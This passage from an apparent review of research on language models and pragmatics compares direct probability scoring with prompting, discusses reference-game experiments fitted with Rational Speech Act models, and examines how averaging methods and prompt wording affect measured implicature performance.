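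Prompting gave higher accuracy than direct scoring in almost every case, the opposite of what Hu and Levy found for grammar. The exceptions were some smaller Flan-T5 models making single judgements. Accuracy was also much higher for comparisons than for single judgements. None of the three prompts was consistently best. The correlations between direct and prompted results were typically about 0.10 to 0.25, and some were slightly negative.

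To check for scalar diversity, Cho ranked the 60 pairs from most to least likely to trigger the inference and measured how steeply each model's accuracy fell along that ranking. A slope of zero means the model treated all pairs alike. Cho regards slopes between about −1 and −2 as gradual. The table shows the results for direct scoring and the simple prompt.

| Model | Direct scoring | Single judgement | Comparison |
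|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Small | −1.52 | −0.28 | −1.15 |
| Flan-T5 Base | −1.90 | −2.21 | −2.00 |
| Flan-T5 Large | −1.17 | −2.37 | −2.24 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | −0.28 | −2.06 | 0 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | −0.31 | −1.58 | 0 |
| Qwen2 7B | −0.29 | −2.25 | −0.003 |

The Qwen2 models distinguished between word pairs when they judged one sentence at a time, but barely did when they compared two sentences. But when Cho told the 7B model that it was a helpful writing assistant, its slope for comparisons changed from almost zero to −1.91.

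Some of these differences may come from the design. In the comparisons, the pragmatic reading was always option 1, and Cho reports no version with the order reversed. A model that always chose "1" would get a perfect score and a slope of zero, which is close to what the Qwen2 models did. The pragmatic answer is also easy to reach by elimination. Someone who takes "The movie is good" literally can't tell whether the movie is excellent, but "excellent" is clearly the worse guess. Direct scoring is biased against the pragmatic sentence, because it contains the extra word "not" and Cho mentions no correction for length.

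The slopes are also hard to interpret because Cho does not explicitly state whether people's answers or the model's determined the order of the pairs. If the model's answers did, the slope shows only that the model treats some pairs differently, which it could do without resembling people.

### Five ways to score the same questions

For multiple-choice questions, the way researchers extract an answer can matter as much as the prompt. In *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation*, Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave four models the questions from Hu, Floyd and colleagues' study and scored the answers in five ways. They classified the models' free responses by hand, compared the probabilities of the answer texts, compared the probabilities of the answer labels, asked the models for ratings, and measured how similar each model's internal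 representation of an answer was to that of the question. They also tried correcting the answer-text scores for length and base rate.

No method was best for every model, and the choice of method seemed to matter most for the weaker models. Scoring the labels worked best for three of the four. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did better when it answered freely, and even scoring its answer texts beat scoring the labels. With text-davinci-002, the best method changed from one phenomenon to the next, so a researcher might be able to show that this model is weak on irony but strong on metaphor, or the reverse, by choosing the method. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that researchers commit to an analysis in advance.

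They advise against ratings, which took more computation and brought no clear benefit. The most accurate methods also tended to fit the human answers best, partly because no combination of model and method beat people on every phenomenon. Once models do better than people, as some now do, a method that raises accuracy could make the fit worse.

### Instructions and examples in the prompt

A few words in a prompt can determine whether a model gives a usable answer. In *On the Dangers of Naïve Replication*, Korde and Resnik (2025) set out to use newer models to repeat the study by Ruis and colleagues on indirect answers to yes/no questions. Three of the six original prompts began "Finish the following text:". Korde and Resnik added "with yes or no" because some models gave answers their program could not read. They also changed the program to accept "yes" or "no" anywhere in the reply, not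 only at the end as in the original.

With these changes, Cohere's Command R+ scored 79.8 per cent without any examples, about 20 points more than the older Cohere model in the original study. When Korde and Resnik went back to the original wording, the model's score on those three prompts fell from about 79 per cent to about 1 per cent, because at most 2.5 per cent of its replies contained a recognisable answer and the rest counted as wrong.

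Adding one solved example to the prompt fixed most of the problem. The model then gave a recognisable answer 83 to 91 per cent of the time and the correct one 62 to 66 per cent of the time. About three-quarters of its recognisable answers were therefore correct, close to the roughly 78 per cent it scored with the new wording and one example. As with the older Cohere model, the example seems to have helped mainly by showing what an answer should look like. Extra examples made little difference for most of the other models, which already answered in the right form. GPT-4, for instance, scored 86.1 per cent with no examples and 83.9 per cent with five.

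Forcing the model to answer in a fixed format did not remove the effect of wording. Korde and Resnik had GPT-4o fill in a single true-or-false field. It scored 80.3 per cent when they named the field "answer_is_yes" and 70.2 per cent when they named it "implicature_value". They also questioned parts of the answer key, which, for example, marks "We're still shopping around" as a yes to the question "Have you found another school for the children?"

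A prompt can also give away the inference. Butnaru, Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice*, tested whether Google's Gemini Flash-Lite infers from roundabout phrasing that an event was unusual, an inference Kang had also studied. One sentence was "The chef caused the butter to melt", and the model had to say whether a description of how the chef did it followed from the sentence, contradicted it, or did neither. On 188 questions, the model scored zero with a plain instruction, 21.8 per cent when told to reason first, and 100 per cent when the prompt explained the principle with examples.

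Butnaru and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has learnt the principle but does not use it by default. But a model that had never learnt the principle could also have applied it once the prompt stated it. The score of zero is not clear evidence of a failure either. The model answered "neither" every time, which is correct on a literal reading but always wrong according to the answer key. The key is based on linguistic theory, not on people's answers to these questions.

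Smaller wording changes seem to matter much less for current models. Cao and colleagues used three versions of each plain instruction, which differed in phrases such as "You will read short stories" and "Here are some texts". Averaged over eight models and two languages, accuracy varied by only 0.26 percentage points between these versions, and by about 1.5 points between different ways of asking the model to reason first. Every plain prompt ended by telling the model to reply with only the number of its answer, so none risked the kind of collapse that Korde and Resnik saw. Averaging over eight models can also hide larger shifts in opposite directions in individual models.

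In two other studies, the main trends stayed the same when the prompts changed. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026), in which copies of GPT-4.1-mini play a builder and the directors in a cooperative task, reworded its prompts. *RegioZH* (2026), which tests how well models understand regional varieties of Chinese, shuffled the answer options and paraphrased the instructions.

### Larger and newer models

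The advantage of direct scoring disappears or reverses in larger models. Song and colleagues compared direct scoring with prompting on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, using 1,048 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. Models below 70 billion parameters did better with direct scoring, and larger ones did better with prompts. Both methods gave high accuracy, but a model often got different pairs right with each. Agreement between the methods, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

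In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) ran a similar comparison on 17 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. The test was closer to pragmatics, because the right answer depended on which word was stressed. If Larry's Pub serves drinks at the bar and nowhere else, then "Larry's Pub only serves drinks at the BAR" is a good description, while "Larry's Pub only serves DRINKS at the bar" is not. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs and marked the stress in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics.

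Direct scoring beat chance in every model and was clearly the best method for the small ones. But some of the larger models did much better when a prompt asked them to compare the two sentences. Gemma 4 31B reached 95.3 per cent this way, the highest score in the study. Yes/no questions about single sentences generally worked worst.

Pasternak thinks this is because models rarely write capitals or bold type for stress unless the text already contains them. Both sentences are then unlikely outputs, which makes them harder to tell apart. In a prompt, the model only has to read the marking. To test this, Pasternak replaced the familiar markings with random strings of symbols, which a model would be even less likely to write. Accuracy fell under both methods, but more under direct scoring. Prompted comparisons significantly beat direct scoring in twelve cases, up from five.

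### Do the probabilities show what a model knows?

Hu and Levy's argument assumes that a model's knowledge of language lies in the probabilities it gives to sentences. This is plausible for grammar, since a model that has learnt a rule should give a correct sentence a higher probability than an almost identical incorrect one. It is less plausible for implicature, because people seldom spell out what they have just implied. A writer who calls a movie good hints that it isn't excellent and has little reason to add this, so the model may give "The movie is not excellent" a low probability.

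Korde and Resnik suggest a test that would avoid this difficulty. Speakers can withdraw an implicature but not a direct statement, so a model that distinguishes the two should assign "In fact, it is excellent" a much lower probability after "The movie is good but not excellent" than after "The movie is good". The scored sentence is the same in both cases, so its length doesn't affect the comparison. But a model that interprets "good" literally would show the same difference, so the test would also need a first sentence that carries no implicature. Korde and Resnik did not run the test because they had no access to the leading models' probabilities, but open models like those in Pasternak's study provide them.

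The argument also depends on a prompted answer being a report of the model's probabilities, and Song and colleagues found no evidence that it is. If a model were reporting its own probabilities, its answers should predict them better than they predict the probabilities of a near-identical model, such as one trained the same way from a different random starting point. The answers showed no such advantage. Song and colleagues conclude that the knowledge behind prompted answers is real but distinct from the knowledge a model uses to produce text, though they accept that larger, closed models might behave differently. Pasternak compares the two methods to speaking and understanding, and sees no reason to treat only one as the true measure.

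Prompting gave better results than direct scoring in Song and colleagues' largest models, in Gemma 4 and in most of Cho's tests, so it cannot simply be direct scoring with an added difficulty. Direct scoring evidently has difficulties of its own, such as unusual typography or an extra "not". As Hu and Levy warn, one failed prompt is still weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. A success can be just as misleading if the model tends to choose the first option or the prompt has explained the principle.

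People's answers also depend on how an experimenter asks. Tsvilodub and colleagues point to experiments in which different tasks produced qualitatively different patterns of human responses, and Pasternak notes that comparisons tend to be more sensitive than single judgements for people too. So a model's answers changing with the format isn't enough to show that it differs from people. A change that people don't show would be evidence of a difference, but none of these studies tested human participants on the full range of formats.

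A fair comparison requires at least that people and models be asked the same question. Ruis and colleagues told their human participants to answer yes or no, but the prompts on which Command R+ scored 1 per cent lacked that instruction. Cho's prompts meet this requirement better because their central question comes from an experiment with people. The direct test has no counterpart in that experiment, so its results are harder to compare with human results.

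## Matching human choices on average and item by item

Franke and colleagues gave people and language models the same written reference game to test whether a model's probabilities could predict the full distribution of human choices among target, competitor and distractor.

A prediction of people's answers can be item-level, covering a single item, or condition-level, covering a whole condition. Psychologists usually care about the condition and treat differences between items as random variation. Rational Speech Act (RSA) models also make condition-level predictions, because their formulas depend on which words are true of which objects, not on whether the objects are blue or green. A language model assigns probabilities to continuations of one particular text, so researchers have to calculate a condition-level prediction from many item-level ones.

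### The game in words

The experiment had 302 participants, all native English speakers recruited online through Prolific. Franke and colleagues generated 100 items, each with three objects that had a colour, a shape and a texture. Every item had the same logical structure as the game with the blue square, the blue circle and the green square. Each participant played two items as the speaker and then two others as the listener, which gave 604 choices in each condition.

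In one speaker item, the objects were a blue triangle with spades, a blue circle with stripes and a blue triangle with stripes. The participant had to choose one of the words "spades", "stripes", "circle" and "triangle" to identify the blue circle for a friend. "Circle" is the target because it fits only that object, while "stripes" also fits one of the triangles. In one listener item, the objects were a green circle with dots, a green circle with spades and a green hexagon with dots, and the friend said "circle". The target is the circle with dots, since a friend who meant the other circle could have said "spades".

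The table shows roughly what percentage of people's choices went to each option. The percentages for the written game come from the RSA model that Franke and colleagues fitted to the totals and that matches them closely. The percentages for pictures come from an earlier experiment that they cite for comparison.

| | Target | Competitor | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers, written game | 83 | 13 | 4 |
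| Listeners, written game | 53 | 42 | 5 |
| Speakers, pictures | 88 | 12 | 0 |
| Listeners, pictures | 49 | 51 | 0.3 |

Speakers mostly chose the target, while listeners were split almost evenly. People chose distractors more often in the written game, perhaps because three described objects are easier to lose track of than three visible ones.

The language models were text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and six versions of Meta's LLaMA 2. The six were a base model, trained only to predict text, and a chat model, fine-tuned for conversation, at each of three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters). The prompts contained the same instructions that people read, plus a list of the options that people saw as buttons. For speaker items, the prompt ended with the start of an answer, "I would choose the word". Franke and colleagues scored each option by its average log-probability per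 token.

### From scores to predicted choices

To turn scores into predicted choices, Franke and colleagues used the softmax function. If *S*(*y*) is the score of option *y*, then

$$P(y) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\, S(y)\big)$$

α is the inverse of temperature, so a higher α makes the predicted split more extreme. Franke and colleagues estimated α from the human answers, separately for speakers and listeners, so each model had the amount of randomness that best fit those answers. But no positive value of α changes the order of the options, so if the competitor has the highest score on an item, it remains the predicted most likely choice.

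As with RSA, they also allowed for a small probability ε of a random guess:

$$P'(y) = (1-\varepsilon)\,P(y) + \frac{\varepsilon}{3}$$

With ε = 0.12, a prediction of 90 per cent for the target, 10 for the competitor and zero for the distractor becomes about 83, 13 and 4 per cent.

Even the best values of α and ε may fit badly, so Franke and colleagues ran a posterior predictive check on each fitted model. They used the model to generate thousands of artificial data sets, each with as many answers as people had given. The result of the check is roughly the share of these data sets that fit the model no better than the real answers do. A value near 0.5 means the real answers are typical of what the model generates, while a value near zero means the model almost never generates answers that fit it so badly. They counted any value below 0.05 as a failure.

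A model passes if the data give no strong reason to reject it, and small data sets rarely give one. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) uses a stricter version, which requires evidence that the model is close to the data. It simulates 2,000 experiments from each fitted model and accepts the model on a given measure, such as how often participants switch their choice, only if more than 97.5 per cent of the simulated averages fall within 0.05 of the human average.

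### Every language model failed item by item

None of the seven language models predicted how people's choices were divided on individual items. Each model was checked once for speakers and once for listeners, and all fourteen checks gave values that rounded to 0.00. RSA passed both checks, with values of 0.29 for speakers and 0.21 for listeners, even though Franke and colleagues applied the same RSA prediction to every item in a condition.

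The language models predicted large differences between items, which the human answers did not show. On some speaker items, GPT-3.5 clearly preferred a word other than the target. The best-fitting α for GPT-3.5 was 0.51 for speakers and 0.66 for listeners, so its probabilities fit people's choices better when made less extreme. People's choices also varied between items, but a plot of the human rates against GPT-3.5's predictions showed no visible relationship.

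People gave only about six answers per item in each condition, so the human rates for individual items are very imprecise. If every listener had a 53 per cent chance of choosing the target on every item, luck alone would produce zero, one, five or six target choices out of six on more than a fifth of the items. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* describes the general problem as a noise ceiling, a limit on how much of people's behaviour any model could predict. If the true listener rates differed between items by a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a model that predicted those rates perfectly would correlate with the observed ones at only about 0.45 with six answers per item, and at about 0.79 with 40.

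But noise does not explain why the language models failed. The check already allowed for it, because the artificial data sets also had about six answers per item. Suppose 83 per cent of speakers would choose the target on some item, but a model predicts 20 per cent. At least five of six people will probably choose the target. If the model were right, the chance of this would be about 1 in 600. A mismatch this large could happen by luck on one item, but not on many.

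RSA's success is much weaker evidence. Any fixed split close to the human totals would also have passed, even one not derived from a theory of how speakers and listeners reason about each other. The result shows only that differences between items were too small, or the data too sparse, to rule out a single prediction for all of them. People may still have treated the items differently. In earlier reference games, participants preferred words for shapes to words for colours, and Franke and colleagues left this preference out of their version of RSA.

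The language models' item-level errors may also have come partly from the order of the text. Each item listed its objects and words in one order, so a model biased towards the first word would seem to have preferences that differ between items. Franke and colleagues recommend averaging out such effects where possible. Their result therefore rules out the most obvious item-level prediction, the softmax of a model's scores for one version of the prompt. Averaging a model's scores over several orders of the same item might give better predictions.

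### Larger experiments with people

With more data, researchers can detect differences between reference games that a simple RSA model misses. Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, built a system in which AI agents write models of human behaviour as computer programs, run online experiments with people and revise the models to fit the results. For reference games, the agents started from existing RSA models and 50,587 trials from five earlier papers, then ran nine experiments with 1,659 people.

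All the participants acted as listeners. They saw up to four objects with features such as a hat, a scarf or glasses, read a word for one feature and chose the object they thought the speaker meant. In a preregistered comparison, the researchers tested the best model from each of three runs on new data from 1,108 people. Two of the three models predicted these choices significantly better than the best model the agents had started with.

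The winning model also matched people's choices on individual displays better than the best textbook RSA model. It gives more weight to objects with many features. When the word fits three or four objects, it favours those with the fewest or the most features over those in between. The model has 17 parameters, while the starting models have at most seven. Prystawski and colleagues could remove several of its mechanisms with almost no loss in performance, but the simplified version still had more parameters than any starting model.

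These displays differed in logical structure, whereas all 100 of Franke and colleagues' items had the same one. The larger study therefore doesn't contradict their finding that a single RSA prediction was adequate. But it shows that people's choices vary between displays in ways a model can predict, so it is reasonable to test whether language models can predict choices item by item. The AI agents in this study wrote programs that predicted human choices, but the researchers did not test whether the agents' own probabilities would have predicted them.

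### Three ways to average

A model that fails on individual items could still predict the totals if its errors cancel out. To test this, Franke and colleagues calculated condition-level predictions in three ways. In the formulas, *R* is a type of answer (target, competitor or distractor), *k* is an item and *m* is the number of items.

Averaging the scores means taking the mean log-probability of each type of answer over all items and then applying the softmax:

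$$P(R) \propto \exp\Big[\alpha\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_k S_k(R)\Big]$$

Averaging the probabilities means applying the softmax to each item separately and then taking the mean:

$$P(R) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_k P_k(R)$$

For the winner-takes-all average, the researchers counted only the highest-scoring answer to each item. *W*ₖ(*R*) is 1 if *R* has the highest score on item *k* and 0 otherwise. They then raised the share of items that each type of answer wins to the power α:

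$$P(R) \propto \Big[\frac{1}{m}\sum_k W_k(R)\Big]^{\alpha}$$

These methods can give quite different results. Suppose there are two items with two options each, and a model gives the target a probability of 0.9 on one item and 0.4 on the other. With α = 1, the condition-level predictions are as follows.

| Method | Calculation | Predicted share for the target |
|---|---|---|
| Average scores | √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.60 for the target and √(0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.24 for the competitor, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.71 |
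| Average probabilities | (0.9 + 0.4) / 2 | 0.65 |
| Winner-takes-all | The target wins one item of two | 0.50 |

The square roots appear because averaging the logarithms of two probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities and taking the square root. This method gives extra weight to items on which the model is very confident. For example, the competitor's probability of 0.1 on the first item sharply lowers its average.

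Changing α also affects the methods differently. At α = 2, average scores predict 0.86 for the target, while average probabilities still give about 0.65 and the winner-takes-all average 0.50. If people chose the target 83 per cent of the time on these items, average scores could match that rate with α at about 1.8. The other two methods could not, because in this example average probabilities never rise above about 0.66 and the winner-takes-all average stays at 0.50 at every α.

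The choice of method also matters for ordinary accuracy scores. In an example from Franke and colleagues, the target scores very slightly higher than the only other option on 80 per cent of items and far lower on the rest. Winner-takes-all accuracy is therefore 80 per cent. If the model samples its answers at a temperature of 1, however, it picks the target only about half the time on the close items and almost never on the others, so its accuracy is about 40 per cent. The benchmark score would overstate accuracy for anyone who uses the model with sampling.

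### Which averages fitted people's choices

The next table shows the conditions in which each method passed Franke and colleagues' check.

| Model | Average scores | Average probabilities | Winner-takes-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Speakers | Speakers | Both |
| LLaMA 2 base, 7B | Speakers | Neither | Speakers |
| LLaMA 2 base, 13B | Speakers | Neither | Speakers |
| LLaMA 2 base, 70B | Speakers | Neither | Speakers |
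| LLaMA 2 chat, 7B | Speakers | Neither | Speakers |
| LLaMA 2 chat, 13B | Speakers | Listeners | Both |
| LLaMA 2 chat, 70B | Listeners | Neither | Neither |

For GPT-3.5, all three methods matched the human speakers' choices, but only the winner-takes-all average matched the listeners' choices too. The other two predicted too many target choices and too few competitor choices. One likely reason is that both gave distractors too much probability. Raising α corrects this, but it also raises the target's probability relative to the competitor's, and listeners chose those two almost equally often.

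Franke and colleagues regard winner-takes-all as the most successful method overall, and it is the only one that matched both conditions for any model. Within the LLaMA 2 family, though, winner-takes-all and average scores each passed six of twelve checks. Larger models did no better; the 70-billion-parameter chat model passed one check of six, while the 13-billion-parameter one passed four.

The winner-takes-all average also needed different adjustments in different cases. For GPT-3.5 as a speaker, the best α was 1.04, so the unadjusted share of items each answer won was already close to the human split. For GPT-3.5 as a listener, the best α was 0.43, which pulls the shares closer together. If the target won 80 per cent of items and the competitor 20, an α of 0.43 would change the prediction to about 64 and 36. A researcher with only the speaker data would not have known to make this correction.

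Some of the LLaMA 2 models matched human choices on average only with a very large α. The 7-billion-parameter chat model needed an α of 14.7 to match the speakers. Given the human split, this implies that the model preferred the target on only about 1.16 times as many items as the competitor. Raising the shares to the power of 14.7 increases that ratio to almost nine to one. The fit shows that the model preferred the target more often, but the size of the predicted lead comes almost entirely from the human data used to set α.

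### "Right for the wrong reasons"

Franke and colleagues describe the successful averages as "right for the wrong reasons". Suppose people choose the target 65 per cent of the time on each of 100 items. A model that assigns the target a probability of 100 per cent on 65 items and zero on the other 35 has the same average. It predicts that everyone will agree on every item, and that the favourite will change from one item to the next. Both predictions are wrong, but the average still matches because the model's overestimates on 65 items cancel out its underestimates on the other 35.

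The criticism applies most to the winner-takes-all method, because it assumes this kind of unanimity. When Franke and colleagues fitted the softmax to individual items, the best-fitting values of α were far from the extremes that produce winner-takes-all predictions. So although winner-takes-all did best on the totals, it depends on item-level predictions that the human answers contradict.

Researchers often use language models to judge particular cases, such as rating how relevant or desirable an option is. A good fit to human choices on average does not justify that use. Franke and colleagues recommend testing each language model component of a larger system against at least a modest set of human data.

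The comparison with RSA is less one-sided than it looks, because RSA also had free parameters. The researchers fitted two, α and ε, in each condition, and a split between three types of answer has only two independent numbers. They acknowledge that RSA can in principle reproduce any split in which the target is at least as common as the competitor and the competitor at least as common as the distractor. The winner-takes-all average can do the same if no distractor ever wins an item. To limit this flexibility, they made extreme parameter values unlikely in advance and gave distractors a small probability even before adding random errors. Still, RSA's near-perfect fit to the totals, with check values of 0.50 and 0.51, is only weak evidence that people reason as the model describes.

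The fitted values of α are a further problem for RSA. The best α was about 3.1 for speakers and 0.7 for listeners, and the ranges of plausible values don't overlap. RSA's listener reasons about a speaker, so a listener who understood the speakers in this experiment accurately would use their α. RSA would then predict that listeners choose the target about 76 per cent of the time, after allowing for errors, but people chose it only about 53 per cent. RSA fitted both conditions because Franke and colleagues let α differ between them. The lower α for listeners agrees with the finding of Sikos and colleagues that speakers are informative but listeners rarely take that into account.

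RSA has the advantage, independent of these fits, that its parts have a meaning, so a researcher can change them to suit a new situation. To predict young children's choices, for example, a researcher could change the set of words that the speaker considers. A language model has no separate component for this. Franke and colleagues accept that a suitable prompt might achieve the same result, and they treat how well either approach generalizes to new situations as an empirical question.

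### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have repeated this item-by-item test on language models from 2025 or 2026. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 are several generations old, so current models may not share their failures. More recent studies of reference games address other questions. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners* (2025) reports how accuracy changes as colours become harder to tell apart, and *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models ask for clarification when they are unsure.

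Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), who also ran the original experiment, compared models with the distribution of human answers in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*. They collected answers from 285 people to 120 implicature questions, which ask what a speaker meant, and tested how well two approaches predicted them. One was a single prompt, and the other was a system that breaks interpretation into several steps. The multi-step system did much better with GPT-3.5-turbo or Llama 3.1 8B, but the two approaches did about equally well with GPT-4o.

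That result doesn't settle whether either model fits human choices well item by item, because it only shows which of the two fits better. The human data are also sparse, averaging fewer than five answers per question. The researchers estimated the distribution of GPT-4o's answers by running it ten times per question at a temperature of 0.1. At that temperature a model nearly always repeats its most probable answer, so the predictions likely put almost all the probability on one answer per question.

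*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) provides better data on individual items. It uses a different communication game, Wavelength, in which a speaker gives a clue to a hidden number on a scale between two opposites. For example, "early winter" was a clue for 70 on a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), and people's average guess was 76.3. The study has 100 items with 40 human guesses for each. It tested models including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 32B.

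The average guesses of the best model in each family typically correlated with people's at more than 0.9 across items. This is much higher than anything in Franke and colleagues' experiment, but a high correlation is also easier to achieve in this task. The hidden numbers covered the whole scale, so a model can achieve much of that correlation just by telling a clue for "very hot" from one for "very cold". In the reference game, all the items had the same structure, and any real differences between them were probably small.

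The models did worse at predicting the spread of people's guesses on each item. People's guesses varied considerably, while the models' guesses clustered around a few values. Letting a model write out its reasoning before answering generally brought its distribution closer to the human one, but every model still differed significantly from people. A model can therefore predict the average answer to each item well and still be wrong about how much people disagree.

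Evidence from outside pragmatics also suggests that newer models' probabilities partly predict how people respond to individual items. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared 42 open models with people on everyday reasoning questions. When a model favoured the correct answer by one standard deviation more than usual, people's accuracy on that question was about five percentage points higher. For Gemma 4 12B, the difference was 11 points across 433 questions. The analysis accounted for question type, so the relationship wasn't just due to some types being harder than others. It also held after the researchers adjusted for how common the wording was.

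In surveys, *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between average human and model answers across 133 questions. It also found that such agreement can depend heavily on a model's training data. One model fine-tuned on survey data reached 0.91 on the studies used to train it but only 0.50 on studies left out of its training. Franke and colleagues' items and human answers have been publicly available for years, so a new test of item-level prediction would need new items as well as newer models.

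## Whether models follow what makes an inference stronger or weaker

Pragmatic inferences vary in strength. A model has graded sensitivity if its inferences grow stronger or weaker under the same conditions as people's, for example when the speaker turns out to know all the facts.

A model can get the direction of such an effect right but its size wrong. Suppose people and two models answer the same questions about "some", once when the speaker has seen part of the evidence and once when the speaker has seen all of it. The table gives the percentage of "not all" answers.

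| | Speaker saw part | Speaker saw all | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 60 | 50 | +20 |
| Model A | 10 | 90 | 50 | +80 |
| Model B | 60 | 40 | 50 | −20 |

The averages are identical, so comparing them would not show either model's error. A correlation would show that model B's effects go in the wrong direction, but it would miss model A's error, because making all of a model's effects four times as large leaves the correlation unchanged.

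### How expected is the stronger word?

People draw the inference far more often from some words than from others. In one experiment, people always inferred "not always" from "sometimes", but only 4 per cent inferred "not hideous" from "ugly". The rate also depends on the sentence in which a word appears. People readily take "some" in "I like some country music" to mean "some, but not all", but they rarely read it that way when a speaker talks about helping visitors "appreciate some of the things that we have here".

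*Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* (Hu, Levy and colleagues, 2023) tested one explanation for both kinds of variation. If a speaker calls an elephant big, a listener has reason to rule out "enormous" only if the speaker might well have used that word. The more the listener expects the stronger word, the more strongly they should rule it out when the speaker doesn't use it.

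To estimate this expectation, the researchers gave a language model the words "The elephant is big, but not" and recorded the probability it assigned to "enormous" as the next word. They converted this probability into surprisal, its negative logarithm, which is high for unexpected words. If the explanation is right, people should draw fewer inferences as surprisal rises.

One difficulty is that a listener may have the idea of "very big" in mind and no particular word for it. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, considered "huge" the most likely ending for the elephant sentence. Hu and colleagues therefore added a second measure, which averages the probabilities of many candidate words *a*, giving more weight to those closer in meaning to the tested word *s*:

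$$-\log\frac{\sum_a P(a)\cdot \text{sim}(a,s)}{\sum_a \text{sim}(a,s)}$$

Suppose the only candidates are "enormous", with a probability of 0.01 and a similarity of 1 to itself, and "huge", with a probability of 0.10 and a similarity of 0.8. The average probability, weighted by similarity, is 0.09/1.8 = 0.05. Surprisal falls from 4.6 for the exact word to 3.0 for the concept.

For "some", the researchers used people's ratings of 1,363 sentences from telephone conversations and took the probabilities from BERT, a model that can fill a gap in the middle of a sentence. The ratings correlated at −0.40 with the surprisal of "all" and at −0.43 with the concept measure. For 148 other word pairs, they used GPT-2 and four sets of human data. The exact word's surprisal predicted people's inference rates in only one set, while the concept measure predicted them in three, with correlations from −0.34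 to −0.42. In the fourth set, which had the fewest participants and word pairs, the concept measure's correlation was −0.17 and not statistically significant.

The correlation is in the predicted direction, but at 0.4 it accounts for only 16 per cent of the variation. Sampling noise probably explains little of the remaining variation in the three larger sets, which had about 40 answers per word pair.

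These results also provide little evidence about how models interpret sentences, because Hu and colleagues didn't ask BERT or GPT-2 to interpret any. They used the models to estimate what people expect to hear. A model could match people's expectations about "enormous" and still not connect "big" with "not enormous" when asked what a speaker meant.

Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert (2024) tested models' judgements about such inferences in *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics*. Most models, including GPT-4, encoded a good deal of information about which adjectives belong to the same scale and which are stronger, but they were poor at predicting which adjectives lead people to infer that the stronger one doesn't apply. Larger models did not always do better. In Cho's study of smaller models, differences between word pairs appeared only with some combinations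 of model and prompt.

### Four inferences and a closed box

People draw several inferences from "or", some of them more readily than the inference from "possible" to "not certain". *Experimental Pragmatics with Machines* (Tsvilodub, Marty and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models show the same differences. It reused an experimental design in which participants see three open boxes and a closed "mystery box", which they know has the same contents as one of the open ones. A character describes the closed box, and participants judge the description "good" or "bad".

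| Inference | What the character says | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The box contains a yellow ball or a blue ball | The speaker doesn't know which, and either is possible |
| Distributive | It is certain that the box contains a yellow ball or a blue ball | Either is possible |
| Free choice | It is possible that the box contains a yellow ball or a blue ball | Either is possible |
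| Scalar implicature | It is possible that the box contains a yellow ball | It is not certain |

In the critical trials, every open box contains a yellow ball and none contains a blue one, so the closed box must contain a yellow ball too. All four sentences are literally true, but everything they suggest is false, so people who draw the inference should answer "bad". People rejected the three sentences with "or" more often than the one without it.

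Tsvilodub and colleagues described the boxes in words and compared the probabilities that 16 models gave to "good" and "bad". They then analysed the five models that did best on control questions. Llama 2 70B and Mixtral-Instruct showed the human pattern, drawing the three inferences from "or" but not the scalar implicature. The other three were less consistent.

A further comparison separates the two parts of the ignorance inference, that the speaker is uncertain and that both colours are possible. Suppose one of the open boxes contains a blue ball as well as a yellow one. The speaker should still be certain that the closed box contains a yellow ball, but it may now contain a blue one too. People accepted "a yellow ball or a blue ball" more often here than when there were no blue balls. This counts against the traditional theory, on which listeners first infer that the speaker is uncertain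 and only then that both colours are possible. GPT-3.5, Llama 2 70B and both Mixtral models showed the same difference. Mistral-Instruct accepted the sentence in both situations.

The researchers repeated this comparison with "or" after "every" and after "must". The choice of word made little difference to people, but it affected the models. All five models showed the human contrast with "every". With "must", the contrast disappeared in GPT-3.5 and Mistral-Instruct and shrank in other models.

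Tsvilodub and colleagues measured the overall fit with R², the share of variation in people's acceptance rates that the models' rates account for. GPT-3.5 reached 0.68 and Llama 2 70B reached 0.66, but Llama's R² for free choice alone was zero. R² doesn't measure whether the differences between a model's acceptance rates are as large as those between people's, because it comes from fitting a straight line to the data. If people accept three kinds of sentence 10, 50 and 90 per cent of the time and a model accepts them 45, 50 and 55 per cent of the time, R² is still 1.

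The models were unreliable even on the control questions included in the regressions, which had clear right answers and required no inference. The original experimenters excluded people who answered fewer than 70 or 80 per cent of the controls correctly, depending on the study. None of the five models would have met that standard in all three studies, although Llama 2 70B missed it by only one percentage point in one of them.

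### What "about $500" says about a speaker

People also draw conclusions about speakers from how they talk. In one scenario, Jamie's bicycle has been stolen and an insurance agent asks what it cost. In another version, a friend who is casually thinking of buying a bicycle asks instead. Jamie answers either "$500" or "about $500". The vague answer should make Jamie seem less competent, especially to the insurance agent.

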